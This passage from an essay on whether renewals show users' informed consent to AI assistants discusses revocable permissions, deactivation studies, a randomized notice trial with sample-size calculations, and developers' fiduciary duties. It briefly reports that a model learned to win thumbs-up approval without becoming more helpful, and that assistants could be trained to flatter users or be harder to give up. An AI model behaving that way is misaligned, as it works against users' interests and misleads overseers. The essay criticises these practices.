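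Michael and Roesner found that agents often make partial refusal difficult. When they tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in mid-2026, they found no setting for withdrawing a folder permission from an old session. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no way to set permissions for the remote browser it controlled. Only six of the 21 research proposals they reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. If a user can't revoke a permission, the fact that it is still in place isn't evidence that she still agrees to it.

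Asking users how much they would need to be paid to give up an assistant provides more detail than asking whether they consent to using it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* estimated this amount for American adults giving up AI chatbots for a month. The median rose from $3.40 in July 2025 to $11.40 in March 2026, while the mean rose from $98 to $124.50. The typical person would apparently give up chatbots for very little, while a minority would want a great deal, and a renewal would not show which group a user is in. However, the amount also reflects the trouble of doing without the assistant, so it could rise because chatbots improved or because users became more dependent on them.

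People who leave can give details that a cancellation alone doesn't, as Hirschman observed. The difficulty is collecting those details without making it harder to leave. If a provider puts a long form before the cancel button, some customers will stay only because they gave up on cancelling. The provider would do better to cancel immediately and then ask why the person left, offering a small payment to a random sample so that it doesn't hear only from the angriest.

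### After a break, or after a year

A user who takes a break can compare her life with and without the assistant, which she can't do while using it every day. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, using software that blocked more than thirty of them. Over the two weeks, the fourteen-day group became a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than the one-day group and reported seeing more people in person. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working didn't change measurably.

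About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and few of them would have thought of loneliness as one of its drawbacks. Some said that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. The effect was small, though, and 42% of the responses from the fourteen-day group described little or no change in social interactions. An individual probably couldn't notice an effect this small in her own life, even though researchers can detect it as an average across a group.

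Two weeks after the break ended, the longer-break group was still less lonely and reported spending less time on AI. Among those who shared their ChatGPT records, recorded use didn't differ significantly. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask whether people wanted to renew anything, so the trial only suggests that a break might change their answer. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) notes more direct evidence from an earlier experiment, in which researchers paid people to leave Facebook for a month. Afterward, those people placed a lower value on future months of using it.

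A provider couldn't reasonably lock everyone out for two weeks. It could pay a random sample of users to pause and question them afterwards, but the people who depend least on the assistant would be the most likely to accept. The trial by Zhao and colleagues included only people who had been willing to stop for $40 a week.

Providers could also ask users about outcomes, which doesn't require anyone to stop using the assistant. Six weeks after a user asks for advice about a job offer, for example, the provider could ask what she decided and how it turned out. This would reveal regret that develops after she rates the conversation, but it would miss any false belief she still holds, and she wouldn't know how the other choice would have turned out.

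Long follow-up studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and approached them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people. The researchers reached 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, whom a company's renewal figures would have left out. But 63% of the original group didn't complete the second survey, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for their absence.

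### A trial of whether information changes the answer

A provider can test whether people's consent depends on what they know. Suppose a new version of an assistant writes better but, in the developer's tests, sides with users in their quarrels more often. It will replace the old version in four weeks.

1. A computer randomly divides users into two groups.
2. In the first week, one group receives a full notice that describes the change, the test results and what they could mean for someone seeking personal advice. The other receives a neutral notice that a new version is coming and that details will follow in two weeks.
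3. Both groups answer the same question about whether to continue, with no answer preselected and the same options for refusing.
4. The provider compares the share of refusals in the two groups.
5. In the third week, the second group receives the full notice and answers again.

What each user learned was decided at random, so if refusal rates differ by more than chance would explain, the difference measures how sensitive users are to the information. In Mackenzie's Mission, by contrast, people who had asked questions refused more often, but they may have been worried before they asked.

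The number of users needed in each group depends on the two renewal rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that if the information made no difference, chance would produce an apparent effect in one trial out of twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the trial would detect a true difference of the assumed size four times out of five. If 95% of people renew after the neutral notice and 90% after the full one,

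n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 431

so the provider needs about 430 users per group. It would expect roughly 22 refusals in the neutral group and 43 in the other. Smaller effects require many more people.

| Renewal after the neutral notice | Renewal after the full notice | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | About 430 |
| 95% | 93% | About 2,200 |
| 95% | 94% | About 8,150 |

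A company with a popular assistant could easily run any of these trials. The analysis should include everyone in each group, whether or not they read the notice, because people who choose to read it may already be suspicious. If only a third of users read it, a five-point difference overall would mean a difference of about fifteen points among readers.

An alarming tone could also cause refusals. To test this, a third group could receive an equally long and serious notice about something trivial, such as a new menu, and a fourth could receive news of a real improvement. If good news and bad news both increase refusals, people are reacting to the interruption.

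By the second round of answers, both groups have the same information, so they should renew at about the same rate. If the group that first saw the neutral notice still renews more often, having said yes once has probably made people reluctant to reconsider, and later renewals would be weaker evidence than they seem.

However large its sample, the trial can't show whether people would notice a flaw that nobody had told them about. Both groups are deciding about the same assistant, so the trial measures only how people respond to being told about a known flaw.

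### Is it fair to delay the full notice?

The neutral group answers without being told a fact that the provider considers important. For some facts, this would defeat the purpose of informed consent. For example, a provider that discovered its assistant was giving dangerous advice about medicines should tell everyone immediately. A provider also shouldn't use the neutral notice to get legal permission to use people's data, since that permission has to be informed.

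In the example, the delay does much less harm because the new version hasn't arrived yet. Everyone has the full notice at least a week before the change, and nobody's first answer commits them to anything. The neutral notice must also be honest, so it can say that details are coming but not that the change is minor. Anyone who pays for another month in between should be able to get a refund. An independent ethics committee should approve the plan, as it would for a medical trial.

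Some delay may be easier to defend than never finding out whether the notices work. Companies already send notices that very few people read, and they can continue for years without learning whether the notices changed any user's decision.

### If the notice makes no difference

If both groups renew at 95%, that would not establish that informed users approve of the new version. People may not have read or understood the notice, or they may have disliked the change but found it too hard to leave. With only 430 users per group, the trial would also miss a true five-point difference one time in five, and smaller differences more often.

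Follow-up questions can separate these explanations. The provider could ask a random sample from each group what had changed. If those who received the full notice know no more than the others, the notice failed to inform them, and their renewals are not evidence of what they think of the change. If they know the facts but wouldn't leave at any price, the obstacle is probably dependence. Approval is plausible only if people understood the change, could easily have refused and still chose to continue. Until the provider has checked, a null result is a reason to put less weight on its renewal figures.

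### When renewal becomes the target

All of these designs become less reliable once a provider's revenue or reputation depends on the results. The provider can raise its renewal rate by improving the assistant, but also by softening the notice, asking when users are most likely to agree, or training the assistant to be harder to give up. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings shows that a model can learn to win approval without becoming more helpful.

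In the earlier example, attentive users renewed a good assistant 95% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, so a yes had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If the maker of the bad assistant raised its renewal rate to 80%, total renewals would go up, but the ratio would fall to about 1.2. An observer who was initially 80% confident that an assistant was good would then be 83% confident after a yes, instead of 90%.

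A provider could also manipulate the trial of notices. To report that its users are content, it could write a full notice so dull that few users finish it, then present the null result as approval.

An outside organisation should therefore write the notices, ask the questions and hold the answers. The lupus patients in Düsseldorf sometimes gave their consent form to their own doctor, and a user may find it just as awkward to refuse an assistant that has been kind to her. Above all, the assistant shouldn't ask for its own renewal. The outside organisation would need funding that doesn't depend on the provider. It would also need some access to users' contact details to reach them, which is a risk to privacy. Experiments comparing the answers people give to a provider and to an outsider would show whether the expense is worthwhile.

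Providers could also keep the answers out of training. Lange distinguishes three kinds of measurement that a developer might optimise. Signals that track benefit to the user cause no conflict. Satisfaction is an imperfect proxy for benefit, and relying on it becomes disloyal when a developer leaves a known flaw in place because fixing it would reduce engagement. Measures of retention or revenue inherently create a conflict of interest, because they tie the developer's judgement about users to its own income. Renewal is a measure of retention, so it belongs in this last group however carefully the developer words the question.

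### Duties that don't wait for consent

Lange argues that developers have duties to users that don't depend on how users answer. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange thinks developers of long-term assistants fit this description because they control how the assistant behaves, users can't check what developers do, and the assistant invites users to rely on it by presenting itself as acting for them. On this view, a clause in the terms of service can't cancel the obligation.

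Four duties follow, and they cover several things that consent handles badly.

| Duty | What it requires of the developer | How it compares with consent |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not to put its interest in engagement above the user's interests | A user can't see why the assistant answered as it did |
| Care | To look for harms that build up slowly across many users | A user sees only her own conversations |
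| Candour | To disclose material changes in advance, with reasons | Informed consent is impossible without this |
| Good faith | To change the assistant only on grounds consistent with the relationship users entered | A user may return to a changed assistant without having agreed to the change |

A developer can breach these duties even if no one is harmed and every customer renews. A trustee who invests a client's money in her own business has done wrong even if the business prospers. A developer that could have detected a pattern of harm but didn't look has failed in its duty of care, whatever its customers think of the product.

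The duty of good faith covers a case that good notices alone wouldn't resolve. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes people are better off with an assistant that resists them, even though it expects to lose engagement. The developer announces the change beforehand and gives its true reasons, but some users return to find that the update has overridden how they had set up the assistant to work with them.

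Lange thinks the developer has wronged these users, even though it hasn't been selfish, careless or secretive, because they signed up for an assistant and not for the developer's idea of what is good for them. It would have wronged them even if that idea were right. Lange makes exceptions for changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse and protect other people. For other changes, the developer should justify the change with special care, let users choose through a setting where possible, and record its reasons.

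This conclusion is plausible for a writer whose carefully configured editor starts arguing with her. It is less convincing if the old assistant had been flattering people into bad decisions, since the users who most needed the change might be the least likely to authorise it. Lange partly avoids the problem by treating flattery as a breach of candour, which gives the developer a reason to stop it that doesn't depend on a theory of what is good for the user. But giving so much authority to what people signed up for risks holding them to preferences they formed before they knew better, which is the danger Carroll and colleagues identified.

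Good faith also depends on consent, because it turns on what users have authorised. Loyalty and care depend on it less. They can protect someone who clicked through every notice, whereas better consent forms help only those who read them. These duties do less for people outside the relationship, such as a brother whose email the user pasted into the chat, because a fiduciary owes them to the user.

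Outsiders would also have to enforce these duties, because users can't see most breaches. Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that shape the assistant's behaviour, keeping records of decisions, and giving independent reviewers access to the developer's data and the authority to publish their findings. Lange says that a developer must give up the conflicted activity if it can't stop its interest in retention from influencing how it trains the assistant. Lange acknowledges that a developer could still adopt the reviews and the vocabulary while continuing to train for retention.
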